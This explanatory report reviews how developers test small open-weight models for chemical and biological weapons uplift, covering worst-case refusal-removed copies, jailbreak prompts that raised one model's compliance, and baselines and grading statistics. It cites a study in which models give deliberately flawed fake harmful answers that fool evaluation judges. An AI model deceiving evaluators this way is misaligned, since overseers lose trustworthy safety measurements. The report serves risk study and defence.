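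Small models have matched, on some of the same written tests, the scores of novices who had help from the leading models of 2025. In Reflection AI's comparison, Muse Glimmer scored at least 48.3 percent on the test of laboratory work with pathogens and at least 43.2 percent on the molecular biology test. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study had scored 41.3 and 25.3 percent. The questions may not have been identical, but a small model could plausibly give a novice much of the same help with written problems.

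Whether a small model helps with laboratory work is less certain. Small models tend to know fewer rare facts than large ones, and even the leading models in Hong and colleagues' trial gave incorrect details. Participants in that trial could also compare answers from three companies' models. Someone who uses one small model offline for privacy can't do that, or watch the online videos that both groups found useful. The benefit in the laboratory could therefore be smaller than the 1.42 estimate, or zero.

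Neither laboratory trial included people with much hands-on experience, though about half of the participants in Hong and colleagues' trial came from biological fields. The results therefore can't show how much a small model would help an experienced chemist or biologist. Experienced scientists can ask better questions and are more likely to notice a wrong answer, so a small model's mistakes might matter less to them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts may also use AI to work in neighbouring fields they don't know well.

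## How have developers tested open models before release?

Before releasing an open-weight model, developers have mostly given it written tests and compared its scores with those of models already available. OpenAI, Meta and the Swiss universities behind the Apertus model all concluded from such tests that they could release their models. However, much of their evidence shows only that a model adds little to what people could already download, not that it is safe.

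### Testing the worst version of a model

A developer that tests only the model it is about to publish learns little about the altered copies people will make from it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested a worst-case version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. This version no longer refused requests, and OpenAI had made it as capable in biology as the company could. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars.

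They wanted to know whether such an attacker could raise the model to the level OpenAI's safety policy calls "High". In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI had recently treated its hosted ChatGPT Agent as High but had judged o3, an earlier hosted model, to be below that level, so the researchers used o3, without its refusals, as a reference point. They also compared gpt-oss-120b with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

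OpenAI's own biology tests covered four types of questions. The expert scores in the table come from the study and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | What the model has to do | Expert score | Worst-case gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers | Answer questions about the stages of making a biological threat | about 20% | Above |
| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions that few people outside the field could answer | 80% (the experts' most common answers) | Slightly below |
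| ProtocolQA | Find the mistake in a published laboratory procedure | 54% | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find the mistake in an unpublished procedure | 36.4% | Below |

The worst-case model was good at explaining biology but worse than experts at working out why an experiment had failed. TroubleshootingBench is the most informative test of the second skill, because a model can't pass it by remembering a published answer. Scientists wrote down 52 procedures they had used themselves that are not available online, introduced realistic mistakes, and described what went wrong. Twelve other experts took the test, and the expert score in the table is the one only the best fifth of them exceeded.

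The worst-case model scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other three tests. In the model card, o3 scores highest on tacit knowledge, but the card covers the released version of gpt-oss-120b, while Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final one. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 points below OpenAI's leading closed model on the tacit knowledge test. A difference of about a point in either direction is too small to matter.

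The biosecurity organisation SecureBio supplied four more tests. On average, the worst-case model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web access. SecureBio's wider assessment also included longer design tasks and attempts by its staff to elicit harmful help. o3 did better on reliability and depth in that assessment.

### An uneven comparison

OpenAI did not alter the rival open models in the same way, and it gave them no web access on its long-answer test. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore underestimated what an attacker could get out of the rivals. This exaggerates how much gpt-oss-120b adds, so the conclusion that it adds little is more convincing. But it also means that the study did not measure how dangerous the existing open models could become.

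On most tests, at least one rival scored about as well as the released gpt-oss-120b. But on TroubleshootingBench, the test closest to practical laboratory problems, both the released and the worst-case versions did significantly better than all the open rivals. The study's judgement that the release "does not substantially advance the frontier" is reasonable as an average, but it omits this lead.

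The comparison group also changed during the study. OpenAI first compared its model mainly with DeepSeek R1, then added Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking when they were released, and found that they had reached a similar level. SecureBio had already finished its assessment, so its figures do not include them. If OpenAI had finished a little sooner, it would have reported a model a few points ahead of the best open alternative, and the model's marginal risk would have looked higher even though its abilities were the same.

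OpenAI had also roughly halved the amount of biology material from several sources in gpt-oss-120b's training data. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability that had not had this reduction, and found no visible effect. The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't show that removing data never works.

Three outside reviewers, METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang, examined OpenAI's testing method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. One of the urgent recommendations it rejected was to score a closed model's refusals as zero, which would show how far an open model could fill the gaps that refusals leave. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refuse the harmless stand-in questions used in most of the tests, so the scores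 would change little. That is probably true, but an open model's advantage over a closed one is likely to be largest on openly malicious requests, which most of these tests do not include.

### Does a result for the larger model cover the smaller one?

Wallace and colleagues focused on gpt-oss-120b because it is more capable than gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released at the same time. The smaller model is the one most people can run at home, but the model card reports no biological-risk scores for it. If the larger model is below OpenAI's High capability threshold, the smaller one presumably is too.

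OpenAI's general tests mostly support this. The table gives both models' scores at their highest reasoning setting, except in the two SimpleQA rows, where the card does not state the setting.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 80.1% | 71.5% |
| HealthBench (conversations about health) | 57.6% | 42.5% |
| HealthBench Hard | 30.0% | 10.8% |
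| SimpleQA (short factual questions), correct | 16.8% | 6.7% |
| SimpleQA, wrong | 78.2% | 91.4% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics, with tools) | 97.9% | 98.7% |

gpt-oss-20b matches the larger model in mathematics but falls well behind on questions that depend on knowledge. Biological and chemical questions depend heavily on knowledge, so it would be surprising if gpt-oss-20b did better on them. Without web access, it answered 98 percent of the questions in SimpleQA and got fewer than 7 percent right. It gave fewer correct answers than the larger model and declined to answer slightly less often. Someone following its instructions for a chemical reaction would run a considerable risk of being misled.

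The inference therefore holds for the High threshold, provided that OpenAI was right about the larger model, but it doesn't extend to refusals. On a set of difficult conversations, gpt-oss-20b gave unsafe answers about violent crime 25.6 percent of the time, compared with 18.3 percent for gpt-oss-120b.

OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss-120b with other open models also doesn't establish the marginal risk of gpt-oss-20b. The comparison included models such as DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters and won't fit on a home computer. Those models are not a realistic alternative for someone with one consumer graphics card. Assessing the marginal risk of gpt-oss-20b requires comparing it with other models that fit on the same card. A small model could be far behind the best open models and still give its likely users more help than anything they could run before.

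### Testing models that fit on a home computer

Meta tested Code World Model, a small model with 32 billion parameters. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* compares it with three open-weight models roughly 4 to 15 times larger. Code World Model had the lowest scores of the four on the WMDP questions. The table shows the other main biology results, with the best score in each row in bold.

| Test | Code World Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b | Experts |
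|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 32.7% | 41.8% | 38.5% | **47.4%** | 33% |
| Work with human pathogens | 31.2% | 39.4% | 33.2% | **48.1%** | 31% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 23.8% | 27.3% | 25.7% | **40.7%** | 22% |
| Mistakes in laboratory procedures (BioLP-Bench) | 17.7% | 15.9% | 12.5% | **25.0%** | – |
| Meta's knowledge test, one correct answer | 69.5% | 71.8% | 71.1% | **76.5%** | – |
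| Meta's knowledge test, several correct answers | 28.7% | 40.7% | 35.2% | **42.2%** | – |
| Meta's procedure test | 43.6% | 46.0% | **51.0%** | 50.3% | – |

Meta built the last three tests with outside experts. To avoid asking about real weapons, the experts chose organisms and toxins that behave like dangerous ones but could do less harm, and wrote questions about growing, testing and storing them.

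Meta concluded that Code World Model performs at or below the level of comparable open models. That is slightly too strong for BioLP-Bench, where it beat two of the three comparison models, but it never had the highest score. The table also shows a small model scoring about as well as human experts on three written tests that the experts found difficult, which Meta's conclusion does not convey.

Meta did not test a worst-case version of Code World Model. It assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. This is a weak assumption for a published model, since one skilled person can alter it and share the result with many others. Removing refusals would probably have changed the scores little, because the model did not refuse the WMDP questions and rarely refused others. But further training in biology might have raised its scores, and Meta's tests can't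 rule that out. Meta says it intends to explore worst-case testing in future.

The evidence on chemical weapons is much more limited. Apart from WMDP's 408 chemistry questions, the tests in this part of the report focus on biology. None of them measures help with making illegal drugs.

*From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the safety testing of Apertus 1.5, which covered weapons recipes. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre lead the Apertus project, which released version 1.5 in October 2026 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Only the smaller model fits comfortably on a consumer graphics card. Because users can remove a model's refusals, the team also tested copies without them.

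The testers imagined a moderately skilled attacker who asks the model how to make a weapon at home. They used English, German, French, Italian and Serbian, and held several conversations in which they pretended to have a harmless interest. The copies without refusals produced realistic-looking recipes, but none of those they examined contained enough information to assemble a weapon at home or went beyond what is available on the web. The team also gave early access to the Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats.

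This test comes closer than a multiple-choice test to measuring how usable a model's answers are, because people read complete answers and judged whether they would work. The team compared the answers with the results of a shallow web search. This strengthens the finding, because a recipe that adds nothing to a quick search also wouldn't add anything to a thorough one.

The finding is hard to check, though. The team withheld its grading criteria because they could help an attacker, and it doesn't say how many recipes the testers examined. The number matters. If one recipe in twenty were good enough to use, the chance that a sample of 30 contained none would be

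0.95^30 ≈ 0.21

or 21 percent. If the testers examined 200, the chance would be almost zero. For explosives, it is also only modestly reassuring that a model adds nothing to the web, because what is already on the web has been enough for some attackers.

Xu and colleagues left biological weapons out of their tests, arguing that these weapons require specialised equipment and that such tests are "not a primary concern" for a medium-sized open model. They excluded nuclear weapons for similar reasons. The equipment argument is reasonable for an attacker working in a kitchen, but not for someone with access to a university laboratory, who may lack only the knowledge. The argument about size is weaker. Meta's Muse Glimmer has about 30 billion parameters, fewer than half as many as the larger Apertus model, and it outscored human experts on two written biology tests. Apertus may well know less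 biology, but the team would need to test it to find out.

The 8-billion-parameter Apertus model complied with only 1.3 percent of direct harmful requests in a standard test, but with 31.5 percent when people had written the prompts to get around its refusals. Xu and colleagues say the main defence against misuse is the model's limited capability, not its refusals. If so, the protection will weaken as later versions improve.

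### A closed model that Amazon tested on people

Amazon tested Nova 2.0 Lite, a closed model, in trials with people as well as on written questions. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as "frontier-scale", so despite its name it may be too large to count as small here. It is still a useful comparison because several open models have similar scores.

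Nemesys Insights, the consultancy that also worked on the planning trial by Gupta and colleagues, ran a study with nearly 800 participants. The study concluded that Nova 2.0 Lite was below Amazon's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons overall, but the model meaningfully improved the scientific and technical parts of plans for a radiological attack. Gupta and colleagues also found material uplift only for radiological plans. The two reports may draw on some of the same work, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other.

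A model crosses Amazon's threshold only if its instruction would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a weapon. A model can therefore help people write much better plans and still be below the threshold, as happened here with radiological attacks.

Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and its monitoring of conversations on the subject. A developer that found the same uplift in a trial of an open model after release would have no comparable remedy, which is a good reason to run such trials beforehand.

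Open models similar in ability to Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite already exist. Nova 2.0 Lite scored about 82 percent on WMDP biology, 71 percent on WMDP chemistry, 24 percent on BioLP-Bench and 29 percent on virology troubleshooting. In Meta's tests, the open model gpt-oss-120b scored higher on all four, by about 12 points in virology. Amazon and Meta may have run the tests differently, and none of the four measures radiological knowledge. Still, if Nova 2.0 Lite can improve a novice's plan for a radiological attack, gpt-oss-120b might too, without Amazon's filters. None of the published tests of gpt-oss-120b examined this.

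### How small steps add up

Developers who rely on marginal risk can argue that keeping a new model private would not remove the equally good ones already available, and would deny its benefits to honest users and researchers. Tse and colleagues suggest basing the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. A release that surpasses them would get the most intensive testing, and one well below them would get lighter checks.

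The weakness appears when several developers reason this way in turn. Suppose that the best open model scores 40 percent on a test of hazardous biology, and that each of the next five releases scores three points more than the last:

40 → 43 → 46 → 49 → 52 → 55

Each developer can truthfully say that its model is only slightly better than one already available, but together the five releases add 15 points. If experts had decided beforehand that a score of 50 was too dangerous to publish, the fourth release would have crossed that threshold with an increase no larger than the others.

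Measurement error makes such steps easy to miss. In Meta's virology test, the margins of error were about 6 to 8 points. A three-point gain would fall within those margins, so each of the five developers could report no clear difference from the previous model. Only a comparison with the starting point, or with a fixed limit, would reveal the overall change.

The baseline has already moved in this way. OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss-120b partly by pointing to existing open models, and Meta then included gpt-oss-120b among the models it compared with Code World Model. Before gpt-oss-120b, a new model that scored 40 percent in virology would have been about 13 points ahead of the better of Meta's other two comparison models. Afterwards, the same score would have looked unremarkable. The apparent size of a step can depend on which models a developer chooses for comparison. Meta did not include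 DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2, so these results do not show that gpt-oss-120b was 13 points ahead of every open model at its release.

Small models have also improved. Muse Glimmer, from August 2026, is almost the same size as Code World Model, which Meta released in 2025. In Reflection AI's comparison, it scored at least 17 points higher than Code World Model on the test of work with human pathogens and at least 10 points higher in molecular biology. Some of the gain may come from differences in testing, and Code World Model was designed for programming. Even so, Muse Glimmer fits on one consumer graphics card and does about as well on the pathogen test as gpt-oss-120b did in Meta's evaluation.

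Tse and colleagues' proposal might not catch this. Small models can improve every year and still remain well below the best closed models, which also improve. They would then still qualify for lighter checks after passing the level that once called for intensive testing. Tse and colleagues warn that a comparison at the time of release can't determine how much harm a model might later cause.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI write that developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could bring open models to the High level even if no single release raised the risk much. They add that even small open models might reach that level if progress continues at a similar pace. OpenAI's evaluation went some way towards assessing absolute risk by using the High threshold as well as comparing the model with rivals. Meta's conclusion relies more on comparison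 with rivals.

### Is a model below o3 safe enough?

The case for gpt-oss-120b on absolute risk depends heavily on OpenAI's earlier judgment that o3 was below High, since gpt-oss-120b was no better than o3 overall. If that judgment was wrong, the comparison doesn't show that gpt-oss-120b is below High.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made this kind of objection when OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b. He accepted that the tests gave fairly strong evidence that the model was not much better than other open models, but not that they ruled out OpenAI's High level. He estimated about a 25 percent chance that the model would in retrospect fit OpenAI's description of High, and a 35 percent chance for o3. He argued that the overall level of risk mattered more if developers wanted to avoid a race to the bottom.

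Greenblatt also estimated that the release might cause about 2,000 additional deaths from bioterrorism in expectation. An expected figure can come from a small chance of a very large attack, so it is not a prediction that 2,000 people will die. The estimate is a rough personal judgement, and no trial or incident record is precise enough to confirm it. He still tentatively supported the release, partly because open models help safety researchers, and thought it would prevent more deaths than it caused in the long run.

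His doubt about the threshold is well founded, because OpenAI defines High by how much a model helps novices but mostly compared the model's answers with those of experts. In Zhang and colleagues' study, experts answered 22.2 percent of virology questions correctly and novices without models answered 5.1 percent. A model that scored 15 percent would fall short of the experts but might triple a novice's score. A model that scores below experts on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench could therefore still give novices meaningful help.

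Later evidence partly supports OpenAI. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, novices with access to leading models from mid-2025 were no more likely to complete the central tasks than novices without it. If gpt-oss-120b was about as capable as those models or less so, it seems unlikely to give novices a large benefit in the laboratory. But the trial could not rule out a moderate benefit, and OpenAI did not have the results when it decided to publish. The trial also tested ordinary novices using unaltered models, not a well-funded group using a version built to be as capable as possible in biology.

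## What evaluation would show that a new model gives better recipes than earlier ones?

The most convincing evidence would be a blind comparison in which specialists found the new model's procedures correct, complete and free of fatal mistakes more often than those of earlier models. Several recent evaluations include parts of such a test, but none of the main ones combines them for small open-weight models.

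Higher multiple-choice scores would not be enough to show that a new model gives better recipes. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) puts the human expert score on WMDP's chemistry questions at 43.3 percent. Two models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, scored 54.7 and 53.2 percent. Both can run on a home computer, and they are unlikely to be better than the experts at writing a working procedure. They probably scored higher because their training text covered enough subjects for them to recognise answers outside any one expert's field.

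### Separating ability from refusal

A new model may produce more usable text simply because it refuses less, so testers need to measure ability and refusal separately.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, did this for 12 commercial models from four families, using questions on chemistry and biology. They reported three results for each model:

- knowledge, from four-choice questions
- defence, from five-turn conversations in which another AI system pressed the model for hazardous content
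- harm, from open-ended requests, with the share that went unanswered and a severity score from 0 to 100 for the answers the model did give

The two parts of the harm result combine into one figure:

expected harm = (1 − share unanswered) × severity

OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo answered every request, with an average severity of 69.6, so its expected harm was also 69.6. DeepSeek's V4-Pro left 10.5 percent of requests unanswered, but its answers averaged 77.1, so its expected harm was almost the same, at 69.0. If neither model refused anything, V4-Pro would probably score worse. Expected harm alone doesn't show this difference, which matters a great deal for a model whose refusals people can remove.

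Jin and colleagues tested the models through the companies' own services, so the defence scores partly measure filters that don't come with published weights. Three of Anthropic's Claude Opus models returned no text in 68 to 79 percent of conversation turns, probably because a filter blocked the reply. When the researchers counted only conversations without an empty turn, Claude Opus 4's defence score fell from 89.9 to 69.4. The scores of the two newer Opus models stayed above 98.

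Testers should run an open-weight model on their own isolated computers. They should test both the released version and a copy altered so that it does not refuse, as OpenAI did in its study of gpt-oss. Because the tests may produce hazardous text, only an authorised group should run them, such as a government laboratory or a specialist organisation with a formal agreement. The group should also give both versions some harmless questions. If the altered copy does worse on those, the alteration has damaged it, and its other scores will understate what the model can do.

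*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) shows how to measure part of a model's refusal behaviour without producing hazardous text. Fourteen experts wrote 107 biology tasks for AI agents, of which 61 are routine and 46 describe fictional high-risk situations. In one version of the test, the agent only decides whether to accept the task and picks its reasons from a fixed list. Refusing a high-risk task counts as correct only if at least one reason matches a human reviewer's. The routine tasks reveal whether a model refuses everything. However, an agent that declines a dangerous task in this version might still carry it out when asked to do the work.

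### Comparing like with like

The choice of baseline determines what a better result means.

| The new model does better than | What this would show |
|---|---|
| Earlier models that need about the same memory | People with one consumer graphics card can get better help than before |
| The best open-weight model of any size | The release adds to what well-equipped users can already get |
| Web search alone | The model provides something that a search does not |

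A new small model could easily pass the first comparison and fail the second. Testers should also keep one older model in every later round, so they notice when small gains have added up to a large one. For the web search baseline, a person has to write a procedure from the search results within a fixed time. Otherwise, the experts would be comparing a finished text with a list of links.

Every model needs the same web access, software tools and time to reason, and the same number of attempts. Attempts can matter more than the model. Suppose that two identical models each produce a usable procedure 10 percent of the time. If the testers let one of them try eight times and keep the best result, its chance of success is

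1 − 0.9^8 ≈ 0.57

or 57 percent, compared with 10 percent for its twin. Testers should also use the compressed version of a small model if that is what fits on a home computer. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard developed in consultation with 23 experts, ask developers to state the exact version they tested, which safeguards were active and how they drew out the model's best performance.

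Testers must also decide which attackers they are worried about. An experienced chemist can fill in a missing routine step, but the same gap might stop a beginner. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes describing the imagined attacker by technical sophistication, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. It recommends fixing these assumptions before testing, as medical researchers fix their analysis plan before a trial, because a developer who saw the results first could choose an attacker who makes the model look harmless.

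### Choosing the tasks

Most tasks can be harmless ones that require similar skills, such as planning the synthesis of a permitted compound, finding a mistake in a procedure or working out why a reaction failed. These are still difficult for leading models. On 100 organic-synthesis questions in *LabOPBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 fell short of full marks on 83, GPT-5.5 on 89 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 94. A better model could therefore still score higher on a test like this, which is no longer true of many multiple-choice tests.

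Two experts then reviewed all 266 imperfect answers. In 159 of them, they found errors in evidence, reasoning or experimental decisions, such as misreading chemical signals or applying general laboratory rules where the evidence called for something else. They assigned no error to the other 107. An answer can therefore lose marks without containing a chemical mistake, so a higher score doesn't always mean better chemistry.

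Harmless tasks may also be poor substitutes for dangerous ones. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) points out that the public literature on a dangerous bacterium differs from the literature on a common one. The literature on the dangerous one may contain less about ordinary laboratory work and more about past weapons programmes, so a model could be better or worse with that bacterium than a harmless test suggests. An authorised laboratory should therefore hold a second, restricted set of tasks about real agents and release only the scores. If models improve by similar amounts on both sets, testers can have more confidence in the harmless set.

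Ackerman and colleagues built a set of 1,010 open-ended prompts about bacterial weapons. They chose prompts that a person could not easily answer with an ordinary web search, because the information was hard to find, needed further analysis or was wrong in the search results. This screening provides a rough web-search baseline, but testers would have to repeat it from time to time because search tools also improve.

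Only 304 of the 3,773 questions in Jin and colleagues' knowledge test concern specific hazards, and the rest cover general science. One model scored 16.8 points lower on the 138 questions closest to practical misuse than on the whole test. A new model could raise its overall score considerably by getting better at ordinary chemistry, which could lead to false headlines about a rise in dangerous knowledge.

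### When the questions have leaked

Public test questions can end up in a model's training data. This favours newer models, because developers collected their training data later, when more of the questions could have spread online. Jin and colleagues drew on several public question sets and did not check whether the models had seen them, so some of the rise in knowledge they found within each model family may come from memorised questions.

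Testers can look for this by writing new questions after the model's training has ended. If the new model beats the old one by 12 points on the public questions and by 2 on the new ones, leaked questions probably explain much of the larger gain. But the new questions may simply be harder, or too easy to separate the two models. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, helps by estimating the difficulty of each question separately from the ability of each model. Jin and colleagues used this formula for four-choice questions:

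P(correct) = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and 0.25 is the chance of guessing correctly. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 62.5 percent chance of answering correctly. One more unit of ability raises that to about 80 percent. If two versions of a test share some questions, called anchors, testers can use them to place both versions on the same scale. The anchors must stay private because leaked ones would distort the scale. Jin and colleagues have checked this linking only with simulated data because they have not yet replaced their chemistry and biology questions.

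Ackerman and colleagues argue that models cannot be trained on their prompts because no answers are available online. The lack of answers makes such training harder, but anyone who obtained the prompts could write answers and train a model on those. Open-weight models are easier to test without exposing restricted questions, because testers can run them offline, while sending the questions to a hosted model gives its developer a copy.

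### What the experts should grade

For each task, at least two specialists should see the old and new models' procedures side by side, in random order and with the same formatting. They should say which one the imagined user would be more likely to carry out successfully, or call it a tie. They should then grade each procedure separately for correctness and completeness, and mark any mistake that would make the work fail or seriously injure the person doing it. The separate grades are necessary because specialists can prefer the new model's procedures in most comparisons even when those procedures are only slightly better and still useless.

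The pilot by Ackerman and colleagues shows why accuracy and completeness need separate scores. Fifteen experts graded 942 answers from an open-weight model that had refused about 8 percent of the prompts. The answers averaged 7.3 out of 10 for accuracy but only 4.8 for completeness. A completeness score of 4 means the answer is unlikely to be detailed enough to carry out, and 6 means it might be, though several steps are missing. Yet the experts rated the likelihood that a user would accept the answer instead of looking elsewhere at 81 out of 100 on average. Many users might therefore stop searching before they had what they needed.

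About 10 percent of the answers scored at least 6 for accuracy, completeness and danger to the public, and 1 percent scored at least 8 on all three. The pilot tested a single model, so it can't show whether newer models do better. Some of its summary figures also conflict. Under a looser rule, 47.6 percent of all answers met the lower threshold, but the paper gives between 76 and 94 percent for each of the nine subject categories, and the overall rate can't be lower than the rate in every category.

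Experts also need to judge the procedure as a whole, because an AI agent can combine individually correct operations into an invalid sequence (*Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation*, 2025). *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) found that models often make unsupported chemical claims in their written reasoning, largely regardless of whether the final answer is right. That study used only three sets of questions about molecules, but it is a good reason not to treat a correct answer as proof that the explanation is sound.

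Because errors add up over a long procedure, grading single steps can understate an improvement. For ten independent steps, the chance that all are right is

- 0.90^10 ≈ 0.35, or 35 percent, when each step is right 90 percent of the time
- 0.95^10 ≈ 0.60, or 60 percent, when each step is right 95 percent of the time

A test that graded single steps would show a gain of five percentage points, while the share of fully correct procedures rose by 25 points. In practice, one misunderstanding can cause several mistakes, which concentrates the mistakes in fewer procedures and raises the share of flawless ones for a given error rate. Results also depend on the user. Someone who notices and corrects half of the first model's mistakes gets the same 60 percent of procedures fully correct as someone who follows the second model blindly.

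### Can a language model do the grading?

Expert time is expensive, so many evaluations use a language model as the judge. These judges miss many important mistakes. *BioPRM* (2026) planted errors in ordinary biology procedures and asked models to find them. GPT-6-luna caught 57 percent of the faulty steps, and only 41 percent of the steps it flagged were faulty. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters caught 11 percent of the faulty steps.

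This failure does not show up in overall accuracy. GPT-6-luna judged 88 percent of the steps correctly and the small Llama model 86 percent. But going by the published figures, only about a tenth of the steps were faulty, so a judge that called every step correct would have been right about 90 percent of the time. An evaluation that relies on a model judge should therefore report how many of the known errors the judge finds.

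Jin and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-4o-mini, with three human experts on 50 conversations and 50 answers. The experts largely agreed with one another. The judge's scores were 23.8 points higher than the experts' on defence, which made the models look safer, and 18.4 points higher on harm, which made their answers look more dangerous. The error on harm may not cancel out in a comparison of two models, because it varied with the answer. It was typically about 32 points for answers the experts considered safe but only about 2 points for those they considered unsafe, so harmless and dangerous answers looked more alike than they were.

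This makes the study's main finding about severity hard to interpret. Severity did not fall over the 41 months of releases from March 2023 to August 2026. In each of the three families with several models, the newest scored higher than the oldest, by about 3 points for GPT and DeepSeek and 9 for Claude, though the Claude comparison is between a small early model and a large recent one. More importantly, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-5.5 scored 69.6 and 72.8 for severity, but 44 and 79.5 percent on the chemistry questions. The requests may have been easy enough for both models, or the judge may have been unable to tell correct instructions from convincing mistakes. Compared with five alternative judges, the judge also favoured GPT models by more than it favoured others. The result is good evidence that severity did not fall sharply, but weak evidence about how much recipes have improved.

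Models may also write bad instructions deliberately. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) gave more than 80 models harmful requests and let them choose between refusing, complying and giving a fake answer. Many often chose to give a fake answer. In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to write answers that looked harmful but contained deliberate flaws. These answers fooled every output-based judge tested, and more capable models wrote more convincing fakes. A newer model could therefore score higher for harm without giving better instructions, because its fakes are more convincing.

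The researchers could reliably detect such dishonesty with simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Testers can use such classifiers on open-weight models because they have the weights, and they should compare the results with expert grades.

A sensible compromise is to have a model score the answers and experts check its scores. For *LabCompiler* (2026), two experts independently rescored the same 30 percent sample of the models' responses, without seeing the judge's scores or the models' names. For hazardous procedures, experts should read every answer the judge rates highly, plus a random sample of the rest to find usable answers the judge missed. If only ten answers out of a thousand are usable, a random sample of 30 percent will contain about three of them.

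### How many comparisons are enough?

If two models are equally good, each should win about half of the comparisons, not counting ties. A real difference must be large enough to stand out from chance. For a win rate p over n independent comparisons, an approximate 95 percent interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The number of comparisons can change the conclusion even when the win rate stays the same.

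| New model wins | Win rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 29 of 50 | 58% | 44% to 72% |
| 116 of 200 | 58% | 51% to 65% |
| 290 of 500 | 58% | 54% to 62% |

With 50 comparisons, the old model could still be the better one, while 200 are just enough to rule out that the two models are equally good. Testers should plan for more than 200, because a new model with a true win rate of 58 percent will sometimes score lower by chance. They need about 300 comparisons for an 80 percent chance of detecting that advantage, and nearly 800 if the true rate is 55 percent.

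Similar tasks provide less information than the same number of distinct ones. Jin and colleagues found that their 200 open-ended requests amounted to only 162 distinct ones, because many were near-copies. If the 116 wins had come from such a set, the interval would run from about 50.4 to 65.6 percent, with its lower end barely above an even contest. Repeating a question many times has the same drawback, though a few repeats help show how much a model's answers vary.

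Looking at many results also makes a false alarm more likely. With three baselines and three measures, there are nine comparisons. If nothing has changed and the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one looks significant at the usual 5 percent level is

1 − 0.95^9 ≈ 0.37

or 37 percent. The testers should therefore name one main comparison in advance and apply a stricter standard to the others.

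A clear win rate may not show that the new model produces usable procedures more often. Suppose that 4 of the old model's 200 procedures are usable and 10 of the new model's are. Both models succeed on two tasks, only the old one succeeds on two, and only the new one succeeds on eight. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as eight to two about 11 percent of the time. So although the number of usable procedures has more than doubled, 200 tasks are too few to establish that the new model is better at producing them. The evaluation needs more tasks on which older models usually fail but sometimes succeed.

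### Fixing the rule in advance

A developer who sees the results first can choose a threshold just above them. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) avoided this by freezing its prompts, correct answers and grading tolerances before grading, and recording a digital fingerprint, or hash, of each. Any later change to a file would change its fingerprint, so outsiders can check that nobody altered the files, even if they stay secret until the check.

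Gupta and colleagues also set their standard for material uplift in advance, as part of their Threshold Exceedance Framework. Each plan received four to six expert ratings, and another expert stepped in when two ratings were far apart. After radiological plans met the standard, Amazon changed the model's training and filters, and in a repeat test the model no longer crossed the thresholds.

The standard requires a gain both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones, which reduces false alarms but makes a real improvement easier to miss. If each test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gain and the tests are independent, both will detect it only 64 percent of the time. In at least one subject, the model significantly improved plans in one condition and made them worse in the other. Evaluators should therefore report the two kinds of help separately, and should at least test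 further if either shows a serious gain.

The framework also has a reliability criterion, which compares experts' estimates for the plans with the record of past plots. Of the 387 chemical plots in one database, 214 led to the use of an agent and 11 caused at least 100 casualties. The technical experts gave the chemical plans written or revised with the model an 11 percent chance of delivering a weapon and the same chance of causing mass casualties. Taken literally, these estimates mean that almost every delivered weapon would cause mass casualties, whereas about one in twenty did in the past. Experts can probably rank plans better than they can estimate such probabilities. The criterion also included only plans made with the model's help, so meeting it does not by itself show uplift.

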